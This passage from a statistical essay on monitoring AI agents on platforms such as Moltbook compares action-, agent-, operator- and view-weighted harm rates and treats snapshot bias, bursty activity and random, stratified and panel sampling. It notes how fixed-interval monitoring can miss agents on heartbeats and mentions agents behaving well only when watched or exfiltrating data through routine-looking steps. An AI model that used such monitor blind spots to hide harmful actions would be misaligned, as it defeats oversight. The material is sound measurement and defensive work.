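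Limited attention also restricts how much people can post. The heaviest human users mostly retweeted, which takes one or two clicks, but a language model can write a new comment in seconds. A monitor who finds heavy users by searching for repeated text may therefore miss a hyperactive agent whose comments all differ.

Extra accounts take people time and effort. Twitter locked millions of accounts a week for failing checks such as a puzzle or a phone verification, and the Twitter users whom Abelev and colleagues surveyed used an average of 1.13 accounts a day. On Moltbook, a single agent registered hundreds of thousands of accounts. Grinberg and colleagues simulated limiting people to 20 political links per account per day and found that this would cut fake news by 32% while affecting only 1% of what non-supersharers posted. An operator of AI agents could get around such a limit by spreading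 the same activity over more agents.

Agents still have limits, such as the cost of running a model and the number of requests a site accepts. Automation also doesn't always produce extreme activity. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) examined bots that sell retweets and found that 70% of them posted between 25 and 40 times on their busiest day. Only 16% had ever posted 50 times in a day, compared with 42% of the human accounts. The sellers probably set the volume. Agents that share a heartbeat interval could be similarly uniform, and operators' scripts could produce most of the extreme cases.

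### Which findings should apply to agents

The gap between a rate per account and a rate per action should carry over completely to AI agents, because it is arithmetic. It appears whenever some accounts are much more active than others and differ from them in how often they do harm. Readers of an agent platform could also make the mistake that Lee and colleagues describe, although the participants in that study were judging people.

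It is harder to predict whether the busiest agents do most of the harm. On Twitter, a few very active people shared most of the false news, but on Reddit, heavy commenters were no more prone to toxicity than others. The answer seems to depend on the type of harm, so a monitor needs labeled samples of both busy and quiet agents' activity before deciding which agents cause the harm.

Agents may not behave as consistently over time as human users do. Supersharers dominated fake news sharing throughout the four months of the 2020 study. Among toxic Reddit accounts that commented every week, 88% showed no trend in how toxic they were. But an operator can change an agent's model or instructions in minutes, and most Moltbook agents soon stop posting. A list of last month's most harmful accounts would have been useful on Twitter in 2020, but a similar list of agents may be out of date by the time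 a monitor draws the next sample.

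## What a safety rate counts

Estimates of Twitter's spam ranged from under 5% to 33%, partly because they were percentages of different things. Rates of harm by AI agents can differ for the same reason, even when everyone agrees on every label. Two monitors with the complete log of the example population could correctly report rates of 3.45% and 0.55%.

### Rates per action, agent, operator and view

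The action-weighted rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. If agent i takes xᵢ actions and a share rᵢ of them is harmful, the rate is

(sum of xᵢrᵢ) / (sum of xᵢ)

In the example population this is 34,500 / 1,000,000, or 3.45%. Every action has the same weight, so an agent with 50,000 actions counts 5,000 times as much as an agent with 10.

The agent-weighted rate is the plain average of rᵢ over all agents, and here each agent has the same weight however busy it was:

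(2 × 0.30 + 8 × 0 + 1,000 × 0.01 + 10,000 × 0.005) / 11,010 = 0.0055

That is 0.55%. An agent that never acted has no rᵢ, so the monitor has to decide how to count it. Only about 12% of the agents registered on Moltbook have ever posted or commented, so counting the rest as harmless would divide the rate there by about eight.

To compute an operator-weighted rate, the monitor pools the actions of each operator's agents, finds the harmful share for each operator, and averages those shares. Suppose one company runs 9,000 of the light agents and every other agent has its own operator. There are then 2,011 operators, and the rate is 0.78%. This is higher than the agent-weighted rate because the company's 9,000 mostly harmless agents count as only one operator.

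The exposure-weighted rate is the share of all views that fall on harmful content, so it depends on who was reading. Suppose readers skip past floods of posts, so that each action by a hyperactive agent gets one view and each action by any other agent gets 20. Harmful content then receives 120,000 of 10.5 million views, or 1.1%. If the two harmful agents instead fill the front page at a busy hour, and each of their actions gets 20 views while every other action gets one, the rate is 20.8%. Some harms, such as an agent deleting a file, have no viewers, and the closest equivalent to a view is a person who needed the file.

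### The share of agents that ever do harm

Monitors also report the share of agents with at least one harmful action. This figure looks like a rate, but it rises the longer the monitor watches. If each action has an independent chance p of being harmful, an agent that takes x actions does harm at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^x

and x keeps growing. Applying the formula to the regular and light agents, and assuming that they carry on at the same pace, gives these results:

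| Length of observation | Regular and light agents with at least one harmful action | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 381 | 3.5% |
| 30 days | 1,471 | 13.4% |
| 300 days | 4,942 | 44.9% |

No agent got worse during those 300 days. Nearly every agent with a p above zero ends up on the list if it runs long enough. Two platforms' shares are therefore comparable only if the observation periods match, and even then the platform with busier agents will tend to have the higher share. In practice the share grows more slowly than the formula predicts, though it still grows, because real harm is less evenly spread than the formula assumes. An agent that has leaked one password is probably more likely than others to leak a second.

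### Why the action and agent rates differ

The gap between the action-weighted and agent-weighted rates depends on whether busy agents tend to have higher harm rates than quiet ones. This is measured by the covariance, which is the mean, over all agents, of the product of two differences, the agent's activity minus the average activity and its harm rate minus the average harm rate. The covariance is positive if busier agents tend to have higher harm rates and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

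Dividing the top and bottom of the action-weighted rate by the number of agents turns it into a ratio of two averages:

action-weighted rate = mean(xr) / mean(x)

A covariance also equals the mean of the products minus the product of the means:

cov(x, r) = mean(xr) − mean(x) × mean(r)

Solving this for mean(xr) and putting the result into the line above gives

action-weighted rate = mean(r) + cov(x, r) / mean(x)

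and mean(r) is the agent-weighted rate. The identity is exact for any log, however heavy-tailed the activity.

In the example population, agents take an average of 90.8 actions, which is mean(x), and 34,500 / 11,010 = 3.13 harmful actions, which is mean(xr). The average of the agents' individual harm rates, mean(r), is 0.55%. The product of mean(x) and mean(r) is therefore 0.50, and subtracting it from 3.13 leaves a covariance of 2.63. Dividing the covariance by mean(x) gives 0.0290, or 2.90 percentage points. Adding this to 0.55% gives 3.45%, the share of all actions that are harmful.

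Nearly all of that covariance comes from two agents. If those two had done no harm, the agent-weighted rate would drop only from 0.550% to 0.545%, but the action-weighted rate would drop from 3.45% to 0.45%. The action-weighted rate would then be the lower of the two, because all ten of the busiest agents would be harmless and the covariance would be negative. So a monitor can't assume that one rate is always the cautious choice.

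Even a weak correlation between activity and harm rate can produce a large gap between the action-weighted and agent-weighted rates. The gap also equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the harm rates times the coefficient of variation of activity (its standard deviation divided by its mean). This last factor is very large when activity is heavy-tailed, and is 16.6 in the example population. If the 500 harmful actions by light agents came from 500 different agents, the correlation would be only 0.08, which many analysts would dismiss, but the action-weighted rate would be six times the agent-weighted rate. Even a correlation of 0.01, which researchers found for toxicity on Reddit, would put the two rates 0.35 percentage points apart in this population.

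### Choosing a rate

| Rate | Value in the example population | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action-weighted | 3.45% | How much harm will reviewers have to deal with? |
| Agent-weighted | 0.55% | How often does an agent picked at random do harm? |
| Operator-weighted | 0.78% if one company runs 9,000 light agents | How often do the agents of an operator picked at random do harm? |
| Exposure-weighted | 1.1% or 20.8%, depending on who sees what | How much of what others encounter is harmful? |
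| Share ever harmful | 13.4% over 30 days | How many agents have done harm at least once so far? |

A team that has to undo every harmful action needs the action-weighted rate. At two minutes each, 34,500 harmful actions take 1,150 hours to undo, and it makes no difference to the team that two agents caused most of them. The agent-weighted rate is more useful to someone about to install an agent, since their agent is unlikely to be one of the ten hyperactive ones.

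Neither rate is the true one. Medical statisticians have debated the same question in trials that assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) describe an invented trial with three clusters of 10 patients, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 over patients and 3 over clusters. They recommend choosing by the purpose of the trial. Patients should have equal weight if a hospital programme is meant to save lives, but equal weight for each doctor may also be of interest if it is meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics.

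They also warn that common statistical models use neither weighting. Many analysts would use a mixed-effects model when actions are grouped by agent, and this model weights each agent by its number of actions and how alike those actions are. If two actions by the same agent have a correlation of 0.05, this weighting gives a harm rate of 0.62% for the example population. That figure doesn't estimate any rate the analyst set out to measure, and collecting more data doesn't fix the problem. A monitor should therefore decide which rate to estimate before choosing software.

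The agent-weighted rate is also a poor guide to how common bad agents are, although people often read it that way. A rate of 0.55% could mean that every agent does harm about once in 180 actions, or that one agent in 180 does harm with every action and the rest do none. To tell these apart, the monitor has to look at the spread of rᵢ, for instance by counting the agents above 5%. Light agents can inflate this count, because a light agent with one harmful action out of 10 has a share of 10%. If 500 light agents each did harm once, the list of agents above 5% would have 502 names, 500 of them there for a single action. Also requiring a minimum number of actions would shorten the list to the two agents that matter most.

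Criminologists do not rely on a single true rate. Plumb's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* describes how outside experts reviewed Facebook's metrics at the company's request and compared them with crime statistics. Police and statisticians count victims, known crimes, crimes they may have missed and offenders. The experts found Facebook's view-based measure sound but recommended that the company also publish measures like these.

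### What usage studies of AI systems count

The numbers of users, sessions and model calls differ greatly in real data. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed sampled records from June 2026 of GitHub Copilot, a coding agent. The sample has 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to a language model, or about four sessions per user and 59 calls per session. If 100,000 of those calls had been harmful, each from a different user, they would have made up 0.013% of calls and affected 0.8% of sessions and 3.1% of users. All three percentages would be correct, and a company could choose to publish the smallest.

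Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the single tool call as its unit because the company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 calls from its public API traffic and had its model Claude classify them. It found that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Anthropic acknowledges that deployments with many calls in a row, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit files, are overrepresented. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the calls, but its share of deployments could be much smaller.

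A rate per call doesn't determine how often a whole task goes wrong. The 0.8% rate would result if every agent took 124 reversible steps and then one irreversible one, so that every task ended with an irreversible action. It would also result if one deployment in 125 took only irreversible actions and the rest took none, in which case almost no task would end with one.

In the study, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Complex tasks presumably take more calls, which would make the covariance between activity and human involvement negative. The share averaged over tasks is therefore probably higher than the 73% share of calls. However, Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, which inflates both figures.

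Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and, to protect privacy, left out clusters with too few customers. If a single customer ran a hyperactive agent with an unusual harmful behavior, that behavior would not appear in the remaining clusters.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses the session as its unit. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic can link requests within its own product, so it could classify each session as a whole, for example by whether the user got what they wanted. A session with five actions has the same weight as one with 500. Each prompt led to about 12 actions in sessions where the user seemed to be an expert and about five where the user seemed to be a novice. If experts and novices each had half of the sessions,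 with the same number of prompts per session, experts would account for 50% of a sample of sessions but about 71% of a sample of actions.

Sampling sessions still favors people who open many of them. The study has an average of 1.7 sessions per person, and someone who opened a hundred sessions had many more chances to appear than someone who opened one. The study also covers only interactive use. Anthropic describes the omitted non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. One would expect scripts to run agents there at high speed with nobody watching, so the omitted use is probably the most relevant to monitoring hyperactive agents.

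OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates in two units side by side. The rates describe signs of distress among chatbot users rather than harm done by an agent, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Sign of distress | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
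| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user rates are three to seven times the message rates. A user counts in full after a single sign of distress during the week, while all of that user's ordinary messages go into the denominator of the message rate. In symbols,

share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per flagged user) / (messages per user)

so for emotional attachment, a flagged user sent about a fifth as many flagged messages as the average user sent messages of any kind. If the average were 30 a week, that would be six. For psychosis or mania it would be about four, though rounding makes this very rough, since a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%.

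Of the two suicide figures, the user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. If OpenAI had used the broader definition for both, the user rate would be higher and the gap wider than threefold. Each user rate is the share of people with at least one flagged conversation in a week, so a monthly rate would be higher unless the same people were flagged every week.

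Which figure is more useful depends on the reader. A crisis service planning for demand would want the number of people, and 0.15% of several hundred million weekly users is a lot of people. An engineer estimating how many messages a safety filter will have to catch would find 0.05% more useful.

### Rates based on views

Social media companies settled on views as the unit to count some years ago. Meta's main measure of harmful content is prevalence, the share of all content views that fall on content that breaks its rules. Facebook explains that content does harm by being seen, and that views are very unevenly distributed. Because the sample is drawn from views, a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter it as a post with one view. The company compares this to air-quality testing, which measures the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

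YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, is the estimated percentage of video views in a quarter that are of videos violating its guidelines. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argues that views are a better measure than the time it takes to remove a video. A video that stays up for more than a day and gets 100 views has less effect than one that reaches thousands of people in a few hours before YouTube takes it down. Both companies estimate their rates by having people or software label a sample of what users saw.

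A view-based rate can hide hyperactive accounts almost completely. A spammer whose 50,000 posts get no views adds nothing to the rate, although moderators still have to remove the posts and the site has to store them. YouTube's rate hides even more because it excludes spam, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. Meta measures fake accounts by counting accounts rather than views. Social Media Today reports that Meta put fake accounts at 4% of its audience in 2025, up from 3% a quarter earlier.

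View-based rates also change for reasons unrelated to what people post. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to events in the world. But an earlier rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, came from changes in how reviewers labelled the samples, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after the platform tightened its rules on online gambling. A trend in any of these rates is meaningful only if the unit and the rule stayed the same throughout.

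Counting views on an agent platform requires defining a "view". When an agent fetches 100 posts in one request, its model might read all of them or only the first few, and people might not see any of them. If a monitor counted each fetched post as a view, a hyperactive reader would dominate the exposure-weighted rate, just as a hyperactive writer dominates the action-weighted rate.

### Incident counts

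Incident databases collect harmful events that somebody noticed and reported. They provide a numerator but no denominator, so they can't be used to calculate any of the rates above.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent failures and security flaws made public since 2022. A campaign gets one record however many actions it involved, so 30,000 harmful posts from one burst could count the same as one deleted database. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those with fully autonomous systems and 8% of those with copilots whose actions need approval. This gap mostly reflects who reported what, rather than how much danger autonomy adds. The registry mixes reports of actual attacks and accidents, where 179 of 202 records involve real harm, with researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, where only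 5 of 285 do, and the copilot group contains only two attacks or accidents. Kumar and colleagues say that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes the tendency to report, the amount of use and the harm per use. Their main case is chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. Reports of such cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They then estimated that conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm tripled from about 4 million to 12 million. The number with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On these figures, total harm grew by two-thirds, while the share of conversations with a bad response fell from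 60% to 33%.

The fall in the share of bad responses is more believable than the levels. Mengesha and colleagues took the levels from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in those tests don't represent ordinary traffic. The true share was probably well below 60%. OpenAI also reported a 65% reduction in inadequate responses in real use, which supports the direction of the change, but we can't tell from a percentage reduction alone how many bad responses remain.

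*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents with self-driving cars by the autonomous miles that companies report to California. Nobody has to register deepfakes, so for those it uses the software's popularity on GitHub, a much weaker denominator. Agents are more like the cars, because the companies that host them can count tool calls or hours of operation from their logs. Outsiders usually can't, so they have only the incidents to count.

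## What a short observation window does to the figures

A company that hosts agents can compute any of these rates from its logs, but the rate over an hour or a day can be far from the rate over the month. Data from one short observation window is called a snapshot, and snapshot bias is the error of treating the rate in that window as the rate over a longer period. This error can occur even when a monitor has every action from the window and labels them all correctly.

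### The example population hour by hour

Suppose that all the agents in the example population except the two harmful hyperactive ones act at a steady pace for all 30 days. These 11,008 agents take 900,000 actions, or 1,250 an hour. Of those actions, 4,500 are harmful, or 6.25 an hour, so the harmful share in an ordinary hour is 0.5%. The two harmful hyperactive agents each add 50,000 actions in a single hour, 15,000 of them harmful. If the two bursts come in different hours, each of those hours has 51,250 actions, and 29.3% of them are harmful.

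The harmful share is 0.5% in 718 of the 720 hours and about 29% in the other two. In no hour is it the true 3.45%. A monitor who picks one hour at random will almost always report about a seventh of the true rate, and will occasionally report more than eight times the true rate. Longer windows reduce the error slowly:

| Window | Harmful share with no burst | With one burst | With both bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
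| One hour | 0.5% | 29.3% | – |
| One day | 0.5% | 18.9% | – |
| One week | 0.5% | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 30 days | – | – | 3.45% |

Even a one-week window never gives the correct figure. If the two bursts happen at unrelated times, a given week misses both about 59% of the time.

Collecting all 720 hours solves the problem only if the monitor combines them correctly. The plain average of the 720 hourly shares is 0.58%, and that of the 30 daily shares is 1.73%. Both are too low because they weight every period equally, so an hour with 51,250 actions counts as much as an hour with 1,250. The monitor should instead pool the counts by dividing total harmful actions by total actions, which gives 34,500 / 1,000,000, or 3.45%. Averaging hourly shares is the same mistake as reading an agent-weighted rate as an action-weighted one, with hours in place of agents.

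### Why short windows mislead

Agents that seldom act are often missing from a short window. If an agent acts at random moments at an average rate λ, the chance that it acts at least once in a window of length w is

1 − exp(−λw)

A light agent in the example population takes 10 actions in 30 days, so λ is one third of an action per day and the agent has a 28% chance of appearing on a given day. The table applies the formula to windows that contain no burst.

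| Window | Light agents seen (of 10,000) | Regular agents seen (of 1,000) | Agent-weighted rate among agents seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 138 | 426 | 0.87% |
| One day | 2,835 | 1,000 | 0.63% |
| One week | 9,030 | 1,000 | 0.55% |

Over the month, the action-weighted harm rate (3.45%) is much higher than the agent-weighted rate (0.55%). In an ordinary hour, the action-weighted rate is the lower of the two, at 0.5% compared with 0.87%. An ordinary hour misses the two agents that do most of the harm, which lowers the action-weighted rate. It also includes too few light agents, which do less harm than regular ones, so the agent-weighted rate rises.

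The formula overestimates the chance that a real agent appears, because it assumes each agent spreads its actions out. A light agent that takes all 10 actions in one session has only about a 3% chance of appearing on a given day. This pattern is closer to behavior on Moltbook, where half of the accounts Price and colleagues followed were active for less than three minutes.

Bursts cause a different error, and its direction depends on whether the window happens to include one. The estimate is too low if the window misses a burst and the harm in it, and too high if a short window catches a burst but omits most of the ordinary activity that would dilute that harm.

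The population also changes as agents join and leave, operators switch models, and platforms rewrite their instructions, so even a perfect measurement of one week could be wrong for the next month.

### Measuring the variation between windows

The index of dispersion shows how much counts vary from window to window. It is the variance of the counts divided by their mean:

D = (variance of counts across windows) / (mean count per window)

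For a Poisson process, D is 1. In the example population, the mean is 1,389 actions an hour and D is about 5,000. For harmful actions alone, the mean is 47.9 an hour and D is about 13,000, because the bursts account for most of the harm.

The index determines how many windows a monitor needs. If a monitor observes k random windows and scales up the number of harmful actions in them to estimate the monthly total, the standard error as a fraction of the true total is roughly

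√(D / (k × m))

where m is the mean count per window. With 24 random hours and no bursts, so that D is 1 at the same mean, the error would be about 3% of the total. With the actual D it is more than three times the total. To bring it down to 20%, the monitor would have to watch about 650 of the 720 hours.

Estimating D from a few windows is risky because a set of 24 random hours misses both bursts 93% of the time, and the counts then look as steady as counts from a Poisson process. The monitor should compute D for all actions using timestamps from the whole period, which requires no labels.

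Moltbook is far burstier than the example. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Moltbook averaged about 184,000 comments a day over 61 days but received 4.4 million on 5 February. That day alone puts the index for daily comments above 1.5 million.

### Moltbook's figures in different weeks

Four accounts, probably under one controller, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32.4%) that Li collected up to 5 February. Of their 118,455 comments with a usable timestamp, 99.8% came on 5 February and only 256 came earlier. A researcher who stopped collecting on 4 February would have had no reason to notice these accounts. In Li's next window, which ran to 10 February, their share was 0.5%.

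The drop is real, since the accounts almost stopped posting, but both percentages are uncertain. Li tried to collect every comment up to 5 February, then switched to a selection that favored posts with many comments. The later window added only about 41,000 comments. The 32.4% is also a share of only the comments Li collected. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* counted 4.4 million comments for 5 February, almost ten times Li's total for all 14 days. The four accounts' 131,399 comments would be only 3% of that count, though Li probably missed many of these accounts' comments too.

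The mix of posts changed just as quickly. Token commands made up 62.8% of posts over the 61 days, but 96% on 9 February, the day the most posts were made. By March, agents were writing about as many ordinary-language posts a day as token commands. A researcher could therefore describe Moltbook as almost entirely automated token trading or as an even mix, depending on the week they observed.

The measured rate of harm also depends on the window. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, used a language model to label 44,376 posts from the site's first five days by toxicity. In the hour starting at 16:00 UTC on 31 January, 66.7% of posts were harmful, compared with at most 27% over the full five days, when 73% were safe. Even the five-day figure mostly reflects one day, because about 82% of the posts date from 31 January. One agent's repeated slogans may also have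 inflated the count that day.

Li's share of autonomous agents, judged by how regularly they posted, depended on the window too:

| Window | Share classified as autonomous |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 2 February | 9.2% |
| 3 to 6 February | 47.9% |
| 7 to 10 February | 39.3% |
| All 14 days | 15.3% |

Li attributes the jump to the outage, after which agents on a heartbeat could resume without their owners' help. But the windows also contain largely different agents. Of 629 authors that Li classified as autonomous early on, 474 never posted again during the study. Moltbook also shortened its heartbeat interval on 5 February, which alone could have changed how regularly agents posted.

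A short window can make an irregular agent look regular. An agent that posts every four hours for three days and then goes silent for a week looks regular in a three-day window and irregular in a two-week one. When Li extended the study from ten days to 14, this effect lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, while newly arrived agents raised it by 4.6. The share hardly moved even though the agents' behavior and the population had both changed, so a stable share is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

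### Changes to the agents' instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instruction files that Moltbook's agents fetch and identified six changes. For each, they compared the seven days before with the seven days after, except that they had only four days of data after the last one. They saw no visible effect from a limit on comments in January. The other five coincided with large shifts:

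| Date (2026) | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on agents' first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on its first day | 32.91 | 3.96 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Cryptocurrency posts per day there | 24,055 | 4,167 |
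| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes visible, looser rules on following others | Posts flagged as spam | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist, with advice against needless posting | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

A monitor who measured spam in the week before 25 February would have reported about half the rate found by one who started a week later. The rate over the full 40 days was 10.0%, which neither week matched.

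These comparisons show that windows differ, but they are weaker evidence that the instructions caused the differences. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 48% fall in daily posts around 1 March directly to the advice against needless posting. But daily posts had more than doubled after 25 February, from 12,176 to 31,629, so some of the fall may be the end of that surge. Even after the fall, posting was higher than in the week before 25 February.

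The new rules are a more convincing explanation for the 88% fall in new agents' first-day actions, because they allowed these agents only 20 comments and three posts. But the newcomers had also changed. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 73,750 agents posted for the first time on 9 February, when almost all posts were token commands. Many of these agents may not have planned to comment.

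The ban on cryptocurrency promotion also shows why a monitor should look at both counts and shares. The number of cryptocurrency posts in the main forum fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because other posting declined too.

### Two versions of one study

De Marzo and colleagues released their paper in February with 12 days of data and revised it in October with eight months of data. The February version described five days of exponential growth followed by roughly constant activity, at about 40,000 posts a day. Its data ended on 8 February, and the next day agents wrote about 371,000 posts. Activity then fell. The crawler collected an average of about 16,000 posts a day from 9 February to early October.

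The number of active agents also peaked after the first version's data ended. By 8 February, 46,690 agents had posted or commented, compared with about 124,000 in the later peak week. Anyone who planned a monitoring budget from the February version would have expected a steady load, and so would have had too few staff for the peak and no reason to cut back afterwards.

The versions also differ in the share of comments on the busiest posts. In February, the 2.9% of posts with more than 100 comments held about 83% of all comments. In October, the 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments held about 62%. The February version fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.72 to the number of comments per post, which implies that the mean rises as the site grows. But the mean number of collected comments per post fell from 8.2 in February to 4.7 in October. The power law predicts a rising mean only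 if later posts follow the same distribution as earlier ones, and 12 days of data couldn't show that they would.

Other findings held up. The average number of upvotes grew with the number of comments raised to the power 0.78 in February and 0.79 in October. A relationship between two quantities can evidently be more stable than the quantities themselves, at least on this site.

Datasets can also disagree for reasons other than timing. Holtz found that 19.7% of the links between agents in the site's first 3.5 days were reciprocal, meaning that each agent had replied to the other. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found 2.69% over 61 days. Its weekly figures stay near 2.7% throughout, including the launch week, so the gap probably comes from different definitions or collection methods rather than a decline after launch. To separate the effect of timing from these differences, a researcher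 should compute the same measure on the same data for several windows.

### Random observation times

A monitor with a complete log can avoid snapshot bias by sampling from the whole period. If the monitor can only watch for a limited time, many short windows at random times usually work better than one long one. Suppose a burst lasts ten hours within one day of a 30-day month. A monitor who watches one random day has a 3% chance of seeing any of it, while one who watches 24 random hours has a 29% chance for the same amount of work.

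The advantage disappears for one-hour bursts like those in the example population, because 24 random hours catch a given burst 3% of the time, just as one random day does. Pooling the sampled hours still gives an estimate that averages only 1.7% over repeated samples. A monitor who knows that the month had a million actions could instead multiply the harmful count from the 24 hours by 30 and divide by a million. This estimate is unbiased, averaging exactly 3.45%, but its variance is so large that no single result is useful. Each result is about 0.45%, 45% or 90%, depending on whether the sample contains no burst, one or both.

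Observing at fixed intervals carries a further risk, because agents may also run at fixed intervals. An agent might wake on the hour and the half hour and work for two minutes each time, so that it is active for four minutes in every 60, or 6.7% of the time. Even over a year, a monitor who looks for one minute at ten past every hour will never see it working, while one who looks for the first minute of every hour will see it working every time.

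These errors partly cancel across many agents whose heartbeats start at different minutes, but not when a company starts all its agents on the hour. If a monitor picks a random starting minute and then looks once an hour, the bias disappears on average, but every look falls at the same minute of the hour, so extra looks add almost no information about this agent. Picking a new random minute each hour avoids this problem and still covers the whole day. Unpredictable times also make it harder for anyone to behave well only when the monitor looks.

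A Poisson process is a standard way to generate such times. The monitor draws each gap between looks from an exponential distribution, using

gap = −(mean gap) × ln(u)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With a mean gap of 30 hours, a u of 0.5 gives a gap of 20.8 hours, and a month has about 24 looks.

The operations researcher Ronald Wolff proved in 1982 that Poisson arrivals see time averages. In this setting, this means that the share of looks that find the agents in a given state, such as a burst, approaches the share of time they spend in that state. Mathematicians first used the result for queues, where customers arriving at random correspond to the looks.

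The theorem requires looks to come at a constant average rate, and the timing of future looks to be independent of what the agents have done so far. A monitor who adds a look after each complaint breaks this independence, and so does a crawler that slows down when the site is busy. Agents can react to being watched without breaking it, but the result then describes how they behave under observation. The theorem also concerns the long run, so it gives little assurance when a monitor has only 24 looks or the population never stabilizes.

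Averaging the harmful share over time gives a different figure from averaging it over actions. In the example population, bursts occupy 0.28% of the month but contain 10% of the actions and 87% of the harmful ones. If a monitor records the harmful share of the current hour at each Poisson look and averages the results, the average approaches 0.58%, while the harmful share of all actions is 3.45%. To estimate the share of all actions, the monitor still has to record counts of harmful and total actions and pool them across looks.

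### Panels and strata

When the harm rate changes, sampling at random times doesn't show whether agents behaved differently or different agents were present. A rotating panel helps with this. The monitor follows a group of agents, replaces part of the group at regular intervals, and labels actions by every agent in it. For example, the monitor might follow 1,000 agents and replace 250 each week, so each agent stays for four weeks.

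Following the same agents also makes estimates of change more precise. If the panel has n agents in each of two weeks, and agents' harm rates have the same variance σ² in both, the variance of the estimated change is roughly

2σ²(1 − qc) / n

where q is the share of agents that stay in the panel and c is the correlation between an agent's harm rates in the two weeks. With q at 0.75 and c at 0.8, the variance is 60% lower than with two separate samples. If agents' behavior in one week doesn't predict the next, c is zero and the panel offers no gain in precision.

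A fixed panel would have failed on Moltbook. Most agents there soon go silent, so most of a panel recruited in launch week would have stopped posting, and the panel would have missed all later arrivals. The monitor needs to recruit newcomers every week and keep silent agents on the list, because dropping them would make the population look busier than it is.

Stratifying by hour means dividing the period into groups of hours, such as parts of the day, and sampling from each group separately. If a monitor chooses eight hours at random, there is about a 10% chance that none fall between midnight and six. A monitor who draws two hours from each quarter of the day always samples that period. To get an action-weighted rate, the monitor then weights each group's harmful share by the group's share of all actions.

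Grouping hours by how busy they are is more useful against bursts. In the example population, the timestamps alone show two hours with 51,250 actions each and 1,250 in every other hour. The monitor puts these two hours in one stratum and the remaining 718 in another, then labels 1,000 random actions from each. The busy stratum contains 10.25% of all actions and has a harmful share of 29.3%, while the ordinary stratum contains 89.75% and has a harmful share of 0.5%. Weighting these shares by each stratum's share of actions gives an overall harmful share of 3.45%, with a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,000 actions from the whole log would have a standard error of 0.41 percentage points.

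This requires a record that is complete at the busiest times, when crawlers tend to miss the most. It also won't find harm that comes in small amounts at quiet times, so the ordinary hours need a fair number of labels. About 98% of the actions in the two busy hours come from just two agents, so the 1,000 labels from those hours provide very little information about the other agents.

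## Sampling whole agents and the design effect

Actions by the same agent tend to be alike, so labeling many actions from one agent gives a less precise estimate than labeling the same number spread across many agents. Monitors often have good reasons to label many from one agent anyway, and they can calculate how much precision they lose.

### Reasons to draw agents

Many actions are hard to judge out of context. A reviewer who sees that an agent deleted a folder needs the rest of the session to know whether the user asked for it and whether the folder held the only copy of someone's thesis. Anthropic had this difficulty when it sampled separate tool calls. It couldn't determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data were security tests.

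Some harm is visible only across several actions. An agent might read a customer list, compress it, and upload it to an unfamiliar server two hours later, and each step would look routine on its own. A thousand polite comments are spam if one agent posts them all within a minute, but a reviewer who sees only one of them cannot tell.

Sampling whole agents can also save reviewers time. A reviewer may need 20 minutes to read an agent's instructions and recent history before judging its first action, but perhaps only a minute for each further action by the same agent.

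A monitor can also sample single sessions, which provide most of the context without an agent's entire history. But two sessions by the same agent still tend to be alike, so some precision is still lost.

### One-stage and two-stage samples

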